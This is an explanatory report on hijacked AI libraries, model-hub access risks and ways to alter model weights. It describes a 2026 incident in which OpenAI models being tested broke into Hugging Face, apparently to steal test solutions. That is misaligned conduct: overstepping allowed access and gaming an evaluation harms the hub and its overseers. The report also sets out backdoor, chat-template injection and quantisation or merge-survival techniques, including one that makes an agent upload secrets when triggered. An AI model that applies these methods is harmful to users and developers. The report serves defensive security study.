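In two of the five cases, the release clearly affected users before anyone noticed the hijack. Google's systems blocked Ultralytics users because the miner was already running on their accounts. Other users reported a processor running at full capacity. But Gooding also credits reports that the published package differed from the code on GitHub, which someone can check without running the package.

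The March attack on LiteLLM was discovered because the attackers made an error. Their `.pth` file, which Python reads whenever it starts, launched a second Python process to carry out the theft. That process read the same file and launched a third, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Trend Micro describes machines crashing as a result.

One of them belonged to a developer at FutureSearch, an AI company. The security advisory published by Openwall (2026) names Callum McMahon of FutureSearch as the person who reported the malicious release. According to Willison (2026), McMahon investigated with Claude, which confirmed the malicious file in a fresh download inside an isolated container and suggested the address for reporting it to PyPI. OpenSourceMalware reports that someone installing `nanobot-ai`, a package that depends on LiteLLM, separately noticed the unfamiliar startup file.

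Lightning is the best evidence on the other side. Socket flagged it in 18 minutes, and a company that scans packages has no reason to wait out a cooldown. The telnyx case also supports that side, since reports from trusted researchers led to the quarantine, but PyPI doesn't say what first drew their attention. The second Ultralytics wave lasted about two hours and 20 minutes before Adnan Khan publicly identified the new versions as malicious, and by then researchers were already watching the project.

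It is unknown who noticed the October attack on LiteLLM. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared at 13:41 UTC, 18 minutes after PyPI blocked the release. Socket may have detected the malware earlier, but the publication time doesn't show whether it did.

The objection is therefore partly right. If nobody had installed LiteLLM 1.82.8, no computer would have crashed, and the first report would probably have come later. It might still have come within three days, because the suspicious startup file appeared in the package's list of contents, where a scanner could find it without running the package. A three-day cooldown would also have given scanners 72 hours to find the file before most users were at risk, compared with the 79 minutes that passed before the first report.

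It's also unlikely that everyone would wait. Many users never change an installer's default settings, and others need new versions at once. They would still be exposed to malicious releases first, which is hard on them but protects the rest by giving an early warning.

Attackers could adapt by writing payloads that do nothing for the first week, so that users notice nothing during a short cooldown. A scanner that reads the code could still find the payload, so scanner quality would matter more if cooldowns became widespread.

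### Attacks that stay quiet

The table includes only attacks that were discovered, so it may leave out quieter ones. Two of the five were conspicuous. One ran a miner, which uses as much of the processor as it can, and the March payload crashed the machines it was meant to steal from. If the attackers had tested their startup file properly, LiteLLM's users might have had their keys stolen that day without seeing anything unusual.

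An attacker targeting one company could make the attack even harder to notice by using a payload that checks where it is running and acts only on that company's systems. The exposure windows in the table therefore show only how long noticeable attacks last. The average for all attacks is probably longer, but nobody can calculate it from these cases.

The best-known quiet attack, usually called the xz backdoor, happened outside AI. In February and March 2024, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan published two malicious versions of xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. The hidden code could give its author access to a computer through SSH, the standard program for logging in remotely.

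The xz backdoor shows how long malicious code can go unnoticed when it doesn't disturb its victims. PyPI explains that the code was hidden in a binary archive file, which neither people nor scanning tools could easily review. The case wasn't a hijack in the sense used here, because Jia Tan had spent about two years earning the project's trust and had permission to publish.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in XZ Utils about five weeks after the first malicious version was released, when he noticed that SSH logins on a test machine took half a second longer than before. By then the malicious versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux. If the payload had run slightly faster, they might have gone unnoticed long enough to reach the stable editions that companies run on their servers.

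Neither a three-day nor a two-week cooldown would have kept out the xz backdoor. A short delay stops a crude credential thief but gives little protection against an attacker who plans for months. A longer cooldown would catch more such attacks, but each added day would also increase the risk from known flaws left unrepaired.

Maintainers can look for quiet attacks by checking old releases. After the March hijack, LiteLLM audited every version from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. It searched them for known signs of the malware, compared their contents with the matching commits in the public repository, and found them all clean. Such a comparison could have helped with xz too, because a build script needed to activate the hidden code was in the release archives but not in the public repository.

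## Could an intruder replace a popular model on a hub?

The hijacked releases described so far were all software libraries. An intruder could also replace a popular model on Hugging Face. In 2023 a security company found exposed tokens that gave it write access to the account behind Llama 2, Meta's widely used language model. But there is no known confirmed case of someone replacing a heavily downloaded model through a hijacked account.

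To reach most users, an intruder has to change the files on `main`, the branch that loading software fetches by default. The intruder could do this by stealing a login or token, getting the owner to accept a harmful change, compromising the owner's automated uploads, or breaking into Hugging Face.

### Roles and tokens

Well-known models usually belong to an organisation account, such as `google` or `meta-llama`. According to Hugging Face's *Organizations*, its administrators set the roles that control access to the repositories. Organisations on the paid Team and Enterprise plans can also divide their repositories into resource groups and give a member a different role in each. The roles within a group, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups*, are:

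| Role | What the member can change |
|---|---|
| read | Nothing |
| contributor | Only repositories that the member created |
| write | Every repository in the group, including deleting or renaming it |
| admin | The same, plus other members' roles |

A company can use these groups to stop its speech team from changing the vision team's models. Without the groups, a member with the write role can change every model the organisation owns, and so can anyone who steals that member's login.

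Programs use a token instead of a login. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types. A read token can download whatever its owner can see. A write token can also change whatever its owner can change. A fine-grained token works only for the resources and actions that its owner selects, such as uploading to one model repository.

Suppose an engineer has the write role in her employer's organisation and in a university lab's. She creates a write token to upload a hobby project and leaves the token in a script. Anyone who finds the script can replace models in both organisations. If she had used a fine-grained token limited to the hobby project, the thief could have changed only that project.

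Fine-grained tokens can still grant broad access. Since July 2026, users have been able to create them from five preset groups of permissions, including one called "Full Access", according to Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026).

By default, all three types of Hugging Face token (read, write and fine-grained) can access an organisation's repositories. Administrators on the paid plans can block read and write tokens, or require approval for each fine-grained token. Approval happens only once, when a member creates the token, so a thief who copies an approved token can use it without further approval. Hugging Face also automatically approves tokens created by administrators, whose accounts have the most power.

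Tokens saved on developers' computers have become somewhat safer. The current login command opens a browser and saves a token that expires after a while, but Hugging Face renews it automatically as long as the developer keeps using it. Malware on a computer in daily use will therefore usually find a working token, though a thief who finds an old laptop may get nothing useful.

### Automated uploads

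Some developers keep a model's files on GitHub and have a workflow copy them to the hub. Hugging Face's *GitHub Actions* describes a setup that stores a write-enabled token as a GitHub secret, and its sample workflow runs whenever someone adds a commit to the repository's main branch. An intruder who can commit to that branch can therefore change the model on the hub without breaking into a Hugging Face account.

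Since 8 June 2026, such workflows have been able to use short-lived credentials instead of a stored token. Four days later, Hugging Face introduced service accounts for organisations on its Enterprise plan, according to its *Changelog*. A service account belongs to the organisation rather than to a person and can use only fine-grained tokens, so an automated upload no longer has to run with the permissions of the employee who set it up.

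As with LiteLLM in October, neither change helps if the intruder controls the GitHub repository.

### Lasso's search for exposed tokens

The best evidence that outsiders could have changed famous models comes from November 2023, when the security company Lasso searched public code for Hugging Face tokens (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). The tokens have a recognisable format, so the researchers could search for them on GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub showed only the first 100 of about 2,400 results, so they repeated the search with different opening letters to get fewer results each time.

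They then sent each token to a Hugging Face service that identifies the token's owner. The reply showed whether the token still worked, what it could do and which organisations its owner belonged to.

They found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Of these, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could write to an organisation's repositories. Lanyado reports full read and write access to the organisations behind the well-known model families Llama 2 (Meta), Bloom (BigScience) and Pythia (EleutherAI). The tokens also gave write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, and read access to more than 10,000 private models.

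To prove the point, the researchers created a new model repository called `test` in the `meta-llama` organisation. They do not report trying to alter Llama 2. Under today's rules, a contributor can create a repository but not change an existing one, so creating `test` is weaker proof than changing an existing repository would have been. The permissions the service reported for the tokens are stronger evidence.

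Lasso told the affected users and organisations. Many of them, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware, revoked their tokens and removed them from public code the same day. The researchers also found that an older type of token, which belonged to an organisation rather than a person, could still download private models although Hugging Face had announced the token's retirement. Hugging Face fixed the problem after they reported it.

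These counts cover a single month in 2023. They probably understated the number of leaked tokens even then, because they leave out tokens in private build logs and tokens stolen by malware. They also don't show whether an attacker had already found the same tokens, which was possible because the search required no special access.

Lanyado criticised Hugging Face for not looking for exposed tokens and cancelling them, which GitHub did with its own. Anyone who finds a Hugging Face token can now send it to a public service that disables it immediately, even if they have no rights over the account. Hugging Face then emails the owner. Companies that scan public code can submit tokens in batches. The service helps only if someone reports the token before a thief uses it.

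### The conversion bot and the owner's approval

A stranger without a token can open a pull request, but `main` doesn't change until someone with write access accepts the request. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could make such a request look official.

Hugging Face ran a service that converted models from pickle to the safer safetensors format. A user entered a repository's name, and the service downloaded the weights, converted them and opened a pull request as `SFconvertbot`. Anyone could request this for any public repository, including somebody else's.

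The service had to open a pickle file to convert it, and opening the file could run any commands inside. According to *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, HiddenLayer researchers submitted a model that ran their code on the live service. Programs in the same environment could access the bot's token, and the researchers showed that their code could send data out, but they did not take the token.

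An attacker who stole the bot's access token could have opened pull requests in the bot's name on any repository on the hub. HiddenLayer also described an attack in which the intruder's code stays in the conversion service and alters every model it converts. The researchers tested this on their own copy of the service, where the altered code was still running after they reloaded the page.

In both attacks, the repository's owner still had to accept the pull request before the files on `main` changed. HiddenLayer expected most owners to accept it, because it came from an official account and offered a security improvement. Google had accepted the bot's request on one of its image models, which had 3.8 million downloads in the previous month, and rejected another request that would only have edited the description. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with the model.

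Private repositories were less well protected. To convert one, a user had to give the service a token, which an intruder inside the service could have stolen. If the token had write permission, the intruder could have changed the user's models without anyone's approval.

The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then. HiddenLayer looked at the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten most downloaded from Microsoft. Those that had accepted a change from the bot had a combined 16.3 million downloads a month. These numbers indicate how many people the attack might have reached, but there is no evidence that anyone carried it out.

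To check a conversion, an owner could load both versions of the model on an isolated machine and have a program compare their weights, which was a better option than reading the file. Conversion changes only the format, so any difference in the weights would be a reason to refuse it. This check doesn't work for an ordinary update, because the weights are supposed to change and the reviewer has no correct values to compare them with.

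HiddenLayer warned Hugging Face before publishing. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's standard loading function has also blocked arbitrary commands in pickle files by default. This removes the usual way to break into a service of this kind, as long as its developers keep that default.

### Break-ins at the hub in 2024

Hugging Face stores the files and decides who may change them, so an intruder inside its systems might be able to replace a model without anyone's token. Researchers at Wiz gained partial access to those systems in 2024 by uploading a language model that contained malicious code. When Hugging Face's servers ran the model, the researchers could execute commands there. Holmes reports in *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw; Creators Share Their AI Skepticism* that they could also read and edit private models that customers had stored. Wiz reported the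 flaw to Hugging Face and worked with the company to fix it.

On 31 May 2024 Hugging Face announced that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for running users' own programs, often demonstrations of a model. Spaces stores the secrets those programs need, and the company suspected that someone had obtained some of them. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder. The secrets included Hugging Face tokens, and a token with write permission would have let the intruder change its owner's models.

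The company revoked tokens found among the affected secrets and notified their owners. It also removed the old organisation tokens, which nobody could trace to a person, and made fine-grained tokens the default. It said it would retire the ordinary read and write tokens once fine-grained tokens could do everything the ordinary ones could.

That last step has not happened. According to its current documentation, Hugging Face still offers both older token types, and organisations accept them unless an administrator on a paid plan changes that setting. Someone who steals a write token can therefore still change every repository its owner can, as was possible when Lasso ran its search.

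### The July 2026 intrusion

The most serious known break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July 2026. The intruders were OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability, and Hugging Face believes they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face published a first notice on 16 July and a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the intruder gained control of a GitHub App, an automated account that a company connects to its repositories. The account could change files and open pull requests. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the access covered a small set of repositories but doesn't name them. If they included `transformers`, the library that many people use to load models, altered code could affect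 users of any model loaded with it.

The intruder used the permission at least once, to open a pull request that tested how the automated build responded. Hugging Face then reviewed its repositories and found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. A pull request normally needs a branch with at least one new commit, and noze doesn't explain how both findings can be true.

It isn't clear that any safeguard prevented a malicious commit. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the intruder still read one stored secret that contained 136 keys. The intrusion ended when the company cut off access on 13 July. Until then, the code may have stayed intact mainly because the intruder wanted something else. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer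 content the intruder accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. Someone who wanted to plant malicious code would have had more reason to use the write permission.

Hugging Face compared its own published packages and container images with their expected digests (file hashes). They matched, so these files were the ones the company had meant to publish, unless the intruder had also changed the list of digests.

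Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's packages and images were "verified clean", but for public models, datasets and Spaces it says only that the company found no evidence of tampering. It doesn't explain how the models were checked. The hub hosts far more models than Hugging Face has packages, and most belong to other people, so the company may have relied on access records instead of comparing every file.

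Dubach warns that "no unauthorized package shipped" does not mean the intruder had no write access. The intruder did have write access to the source code, though the company found no harmful change there. The company also found no change to the models, but neither Dubach nor noze reports whether the intruder's control over production systems would have allowed it to alter stored model files.

Users can check individual models without relying on Hugging Face's records. Someone who downloaded a checkpoint before 11 July can compare the hashes of those files with the hashes of a fresh download of the same revision. If they match, nobody has altered that revision since the first download. A large company that keeps its own copies of the models it uses could do this for all of them.

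A month after the intrusion, no outside party had confirmed Hugging Face's findings. Forensic specialists had helped the company, but the published findings are its own. OpenAI had announced an assessment by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit organisations that study risks from AI, but Dubach had found no public results by 16 August. Hugging Face has since corrected several details of its account, including how long the intrusion lasted and who had deployed some of the software involved, but the corrections did not change its findings about models and packages.

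### Has anyone replaced a popular checkpoint?

Hugging Face's disclosures of 2024 and 2026 contain no confirmed case of an intruder using a hijacked account to replace a heavily downloaded checkpoint. Neither do the studies of the hub by Lasso, HiddenLayer and Wiz, or the published accounts of AI library hijackings between 2024 and 2026. This evidence comes from published reports, not a search of the hub itself, and a company that discovered such a replacement in its own repository might have fixed it without disclosing it.

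In the closest case with a large audience, the attackers imitated a model instead of replacing it, so they did not need access to the publisher's account. On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found malware in `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, a repository that imitated a model OpenAI had released and copied its description almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

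The lack of cases may mean that attackers had little use for model repositories. Unlike a hijacked library, replaced weights in the safetensors format don't run any code on the victim's machine, so they would appeal mainly to someone who wanted to change how the model behaves. A shortage of stolen tokens is an unlikely explanation, because attackers collected credentials on a large scale in 2026 and some of their malware searched for Hugging Face tokens.

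Someone may also have replaced a checkpoint without anyone noticing. A researcher could check for this by using the hub's commit histories to list popular models whose weights changed long after their release, then asking each owner whether the change was intended. This would reveal a replacement uploaded with a stolen token, because the upload would normally appear as a commit. It could miss a replacement made from inside Hugging Face's systems by altering the stored files without creating a commit.

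## What would a silently altered checkpoint do to the people who use it?

An altered checkpoint can run an intruder's code on the computer that loads it, as a hijacked library does, or it can change how the model behaves. A safer file format prevents some of the code execution, but no format can prevent changed behaviour, because altered weights are still valid numbers.

### Code that runs when a model loads

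Pickle is Python's general-purpose format for saving objects to disk. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and some instructions call a function with arguments from the file. For model weights, the function would normally create an array of numbers, but the file can name almost any function Python can find, including one that runs a shell command. The command runs while the file is loading, and the model can then work normally. PyTorch now blocks such commands by default, but people who use an older version or have turned off the restriction are still exposed.

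Opening a safetensors file can't run a command, because the file has no instructions to execute. It lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. However, an intruder with write access could replace the safetensors file with a pickle file, which can contain such instructions, and a loader that accepts both formats would then open the pickle file.

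A configuration file can also lead to code. The loader needs code for the model's architecture as well as its weights, and the `transformers` library includes that code for common architectures. For an unusual one, the developers can put a Python file in the repository and name it in `config.json`, as in this invented example:

```
"auto_map": {"AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_example.ExampleModel"}
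```

With `trust_remote_code=True`, the loader downloads and runs the Python file named in the `auto_map` entry of the checkpoint's `config.json`, such as `modeling_example.py`. If an intruder later changes that file, even a user who read the original will run the new version unless she pinned the revision. The entry can also name a file in a different repository, which needs its own pin.

The chat template is a less obvious risk. A chat model reads one continuous text, so software must join the user's messages to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and mark who is speaking. The template controls this step and can contain conditions, such as adding a sentence only if a certain word appears. In GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, the template is in the same file as the weights and loads automatically. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors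 via Chat Templates* (2026), changing the template takes only ordinary file-editing tools.

The attack in *BadTemplate* (2026) uses the chat template to add a hidden instruction to the system prompt, telling the model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger word appears. The user sees her message and the reply, but not the combined text that the model received, although anyone who opens the template can read the added instruction. The template can change the model's answers, but it shouldn't be able to start programs, because Hugging Face's library runs templates in a restricted environment.

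| What the intruder changes | Possible effect | Does safetensors prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in a pickle file | Commands run during loading | Yes, if the loader uses the safetensors file |
| Python code named in the configuration | Commands run if the user allows custom code | No |
| Chat template | The model receives hidden instructions | No |
| The values of the weights | The model behaves differently | No |

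### Changing what a model says about one subject

A targeted edit changes a model's answers about one subject and leaves the rest nearly as they were. Huynh and Hardouin demonstrated such an edit in 2023 for the company Mithril Security. In *PoisonGPT*, they edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon.

They used a published method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. Inside a language model, a list of numbers *x* represents the subject under discussion. One of the layers multiplies *x* by a large table of weights, *W*, and the result helps later layers recall facts about the subject. ROME adds a correction to the table, so the layer's output becomes:

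```
W x + u (v · x)
```

The number `v · x` measures how well the subject matches the one the editor wants to change, and *u* pushes the answer towards the new "fact". For "first man who landed on the moon", the number is large and the model outputs "Gagarin". For most other subjects, it is close to zero, so the output barely changes.

Huynh and Hardouin compared the edited and original models on ToxiGen, a test of how well a model recognises hateful statements. The models' accuracy differed by only 0.1 per cent. This is good evidence that the edit did no broad damage, but it is little help in judging whether a test of factual knowledge would have caught the edit, since ToxiGen doesn't cover the moon landing.

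Mithril Security published its PoisonGPT model under `EleuterAI`, without the "h", and noted that only EleutherAI's administrators could upload to the real account. A hijacker with an administrator's credentials could upload an altered model under the correct name.

### Backdoors that respond to a trigger

The Gagarin edit affects everyone who asks about the moon landing, whereas ordinary users may never encounter a backdoor, because it affects only inputs that contain the attacker's trigger.

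In an early experiment on language models, Kurita, Michel and Neubig altered BERT so that rare strings such as "cf" would make it classify a negative film review as positive (*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, 2020). Inserting "cf" into one negative review raised the model's confidence that the review was positive from 0.1 to 100 per cent.

The difficulty was that people who download BERT usually fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on their own examples, and this can overwrite a backdoor. Kurita and colleagues estimated the effect of one small training step as follows:

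```
change in backdoor error ≈ − step size × (gradient of backdoor error · gradient of user's error)
```

A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights increases an error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the gradients for the user's task and the backdoor point in broadly the same direction, the user's training also makes the backdoor more reliable, but if they point in opposite directions, it gradually weakens the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues therefore penalised opposing gradients when they prepared the model.

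They also gave the trigger strings a starting representation averaged from those of ten words associated with praise. Fine-tuning hardly changed this representation because the strings are rare in ordinary text.

After fine-tuning on film reviews, the trigger changed the classification of every negative review in the test. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.3 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent for a clean model. The attack worked even when the researchers prepared it with reviews from a different source, although a simpler method succeeded only 14.5 per cent of the time in one such case. The names of five technology companies also worked as triggers, so a company could in principle use the attack to make reviews of itself look better.

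The attack did much worse on spam: only about 58 per cent of spam emails got past the altered filter, perhaps because spam contains so many other clues. The film-review backdoor also weakened when the researchers raised the fine-tuning learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Its success fell to 65 per cent when they raised the rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005.

### What it costs to make one now

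In 2020, adding a backdoor to a model took specialist knowledge and a training run. AI models can now carry out much of the process by editing another model's weights directly. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek Flash, an inexpensive model, a plain-text description of a backdoor and a few hundred labelled reviews. The trigger, a single "§" straight after the word "Sentiment:", was meant to turn a positive classification into a negative one. DeepSeek Flash had no training tools and no advice on which layer to edit.

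The attack succeeded in all 18 sessions, on three models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters (individual weights). The trigger worked on 99.2 per cent of positive reviews on average. A session cost $1.74 and took 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card. In one session, the attack changed a single neuron, which accounted for 6,144 of the model's 1.24 billion parameters. Average scores on seven multiple-choice tests changed by 0.07 percentage points.

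In every session, the first edit also affected strings similar to the intended one, such as "§§", raising errors there by 25 to 55 percentage points, and DeepSeek Flash needed several revisions to narrow it. In the only session where DeepSeek Flash edited a middle layer instead of the last one, the model's score on a mathematics test fell by 6.25 points. The experiment covered only one simple task and small models.

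The choice of AI editor matters as well. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested five editors without letting them run the target model or see examples of its task. All five put a backdoor in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also succeeded with an image classifier and a small language model.

Larger models are harder to attack but still vulnerable. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) made AI agents issue a malicious shell command. They looked for neurons in the model's last layer that have almost no effect on ordinary text, and rewrote a few of them to respond only to a trigger. Each rewritten neuron makes the model produce one token (a word or part of one), and together these tokens form the command. A command of a few tokens is enough to download and run a much longer program.

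Editing seven neurons with 23 examples made an 8-billion-parameter model produce the command at least 98.8 per cent of the time when the trigger was present, and never without it. On Qwen3.6-27B, the trigger worked 51 per cent of the time with 23 examples and 83.7 per cent with 2,393. The command also has to match the format that the agent's software requires. When Zeng and colleagues moved an edited model to an agent format it had not been fitted to, it produced exactly the right action 40 per cent of the time.

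Image models are vulnerable too. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude models edit three models that screen images for unsafe content. The edited models approved 93 to 100 per cent of the images they would otherwise have rejected when a pattern invisible to people was added to them. Each successful edit cost about $10 to $30, and Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one of the attempts.

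### Fine-tuning

Many people fine-tune a model, compress it or combine it with other models before they use it. Each of these changes can damage a backdoor, but an attacker who expects a particular change can prepare for it.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) started with a backdoor that worked every time, but only 70 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on clean examples of the same task. They then chose the trigger's wording to align the backdoor's gradient with that of ordinary training, an idea Kurita and colleagues had used. The new backdoor still worked every time after the same fine-tuning.

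Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They put a backdoor into three coding models. When an agent read a code comment containing "TEST MODE", it was supposed to upload the project's `.env` file, where programmers often keep passwords and keys. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first by fine-tuning them on examples of successful programming work and then by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks. The table gives the percentage of 100 triggered tests in which the agent tried to upload the file.

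| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

The ordinary backdoor worked every time before this training, so fine-tuning removed most of it. Reinforcement learning then made almost no difference, probably because rewarding a model for solving tasks doesn't train away its response to a comment that never appears in training. A developer therefore can't count on reinforcement learning to remove the rest of the backdoor.

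The hardened backdoor lasted much better than the ordinary one, but both versions made the largest model much worse at programming. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7 per cent of a standard set of programming tasks. Before the developer had trained it, the altered model solved only 6.7 per cent with the ordinary backdoor and 5.3 per cent with the hardened one. Anyone who compared it with the original would have seen that something was wrong.

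Fine-tuning can even switch on a harmful behaviour. In *Watch your steps* (2025), the attacker simulates a user's future fine-tuning while preparing the model. The released model seems harmless, but after the user fine-tunes it on harmless data, it may insert advertisements, refuse reasonable requests or become easier to jailbreak. Testing the model before fine-tuning would miss this, so a developer would have to test it again afterwards.

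### Quantisation

Quantisation rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits, which lets a large model fit on a smaller computer. An attacker can exploit this rounding.

Suppose a simple quantisation method rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, so that 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker trains a malicious model and notes the range of values that round to the same number as each of its weights. Then the attacker retrains the model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its range. The published model passes its tests, but anyone who quantises it gets the same rounded weights as the malicious model.

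GGUF's usual methods are more complicated because they adjust the rounding to fit each block of weights, so *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) estimated the ranges instead of calculating them exactly. The attack still worked on three language models and nine types of GGUF quantisation. The paper reports that the full-precision and quantised versions differed by 88.7 percentage points in writing insecure code, 85 points in inserting chosen content and 30.1 points in refusing harmless requests.

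Quantisation has a less predictable effect on a backdoor that was not designed for it. Dabholkar and colleagues quantised the image models that Claude had edited, and one content filter kept its backdoor in full at both compression levels they tried. In most other cases the trigger stopped working, but the model's ordinary answers also became wrong or unreadable, which a user would notice at once.

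Quantisation can remove a backdoor without ruining the model, but a user cannot know in advance whether it will. Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that quantisation either leaves the backdoor in place or ruins the model. In their own results, however, one edited filter lost its backdoor after 4-bit quantisation and still agreed with the unedited model on 98 per cent of ordinary inputs.

### Merging

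Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models that share the same base. It takes little compute because it needs no training, and it dilutes traits that only one of the models has.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, merged a backdoored version of Llama-3-8B with two clean ones. An ordinary backdoor that had worked every time stopped working entirely after the merge. They then built a second backdoor by isolating the weight changes that produced the backdoor, removing many of the smaller ones and doubling the rest. After merging, the second backdoor worked in about 92 to 100 per cent of tests across four merging methods.

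The attack became weak when the malicious model made up only a small part of the mixture, although a share of one fifth was still enough. Tripling the strength instead of doubling it hurt the merged model's ordinary performance, lowering its score on one task from about 85 to 70 per cent.

Other backdoors stay inactive until someone merges the model, as in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026). Attempts to clean the model before merging weakened that attack somewhat. Fine-tuning could also activate the backdoor early, giving the developer a chance to find it.

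An ordinary backdoor often fades when users change a model, but one built for a particular change can survive it. To build one, the attacker has to guess which change users will make and do more work than a $1.74 edit requires. Liu and colleagues did not test whether their inexpensive edits survive further training.

### How derived models inherit an alteration

A change that survives can spread to models made from the altered one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if someone made it by further training, quantising or merging another model's weights. It excludes models that share only the architecture or code, which wouldn't inherit altered weights.

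Popular base models can have many derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 language model and contains 146 derivatives, many from developers outside IBM. Some trees span many generations, so a developer may be working with a descendant of a base model without ever having downloaded the base model.

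An intruder who replaced Granite 3.1 today would not thereby alter those 146 models. Most derivatives contain their own copy of the weights, so what matters is when each developer downloaded the base. Suppose an intruder replaces a base model on 3 March and its owner restores it on 6 March:

- A derivative made from a February download is clean.
- A derivative made from a download on 4 March starts from the altered weights, even if its developer doesn't publish it until May.
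- A derivative made from a download on 7 March is clean, unless its developer also merged in an affected model.

Restoring the base model does not fix the derivative published in May. Its developer has to find out about the attack, work out which revision they downloaded and rebuild the derivative.

A derivative's publication date is only a rough guide to whether it is affected. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses 3.02 million links between parent and child models, grouped by the month the child appeared. After an attack, such records could help investigators list models to check, but the investigators would still need to ask each developer for the date or commit hash of the download.

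Adapters are an exception to this timing rule. An adapter is a small file of changes that software applies to a base model each time the model loads. It doesn't contain the base model's weights, so an old adapter can run on base weights that an intruder altered recently.

Quantised copies may spread an alteration furthest. Volunteers often convert a new model to GGUF and publish the copy for people with ordinary computers. Egashira and colleagues counted more than 70,000 shared models in the GGUF formats they studied. If a volunteer converts the base model during an attack, people can keep downloading the altered version from the volunteer's account long after the owner has repaired the original.

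### Would an attacker prefer weights to a library?

For an attacker, the main advantage of altered weights is that they work without starting another program or contacting a server. A hijacked library that steals passwords has to read files and send them somewhere, and security software can detect both. A model altered to approve a forbidden image does the same calculations as the original, with slightly different numbers.

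That advantage mostly disappears when the model controls an agent. The command in Zeng and colleagues' experiment starts a program and connects to a server, so it would appear in the machine's logs. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an agent whose altered weights make it leak data through DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. The leak is meant to be hard to spot, but it still produces network traffic.

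Altered weights also produce failures that look like ordinary mistakes, since unaltered models get facts wrong and misjudge images too. One of the image filters that Dabholkar and colleagues edited had scored only 0.67 out of 1 on a standard test before the edit, so another wrongly approved image would hardly stand out. If someone did complain, the developers would probably blame the model's training before they suspected an intruder.

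Unlike the payload in a hijacked library, a backdoor is useless until its trigger reaches the model. How hard it is to deliver a trigger depends on how people use the model. Anyone can send a picture to a public image filter, and an attacker can leave a comment in public code that a coding agent will read. But a company's internal chatbot may never receive text from outside.

An attacker doesn't need to deliver a trigger that will appear in normal use, such as a date, the name of a company's repository, or, as in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, the set of tools available to the agent. But the more common the trigger, the more likely someone is to set it off during testing. A targeted edit needs no delivery, but anyone who asks the relevant question can see the result.

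The skill and computing costs involved once made such attacks seem unlikely, but that argument is weaker now that an inexpensive model can make a narrow edit in 15 minutes. Cost still matters for an attacker who wants a backdoor that works reliably in a large model, survives fine-tuning and leaves the model's other abilities intact. None of these experiments achieved all three in a model with 30 billion parameters or more.

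The most persuasive argument against altering weights is that an attacker can use stolen credentials sooner. The attacker who hijacked LiteLLM in October was testing stolen cloud logins the same day. Someone who alters a model has to wait until other people download it, use it and enter the input that triggers the altered behavior. Even then, the attacker may not learn who is using it.

An ordinary thief who obtained a write token for a popular model would make money faster by adding malicious Python code or a pickle file that steals keys from whoever loads it than by putting a backdoor in the weights. This attack would reach fewer people than a hijacked library, because many users load safetensors and don't allow custom code.

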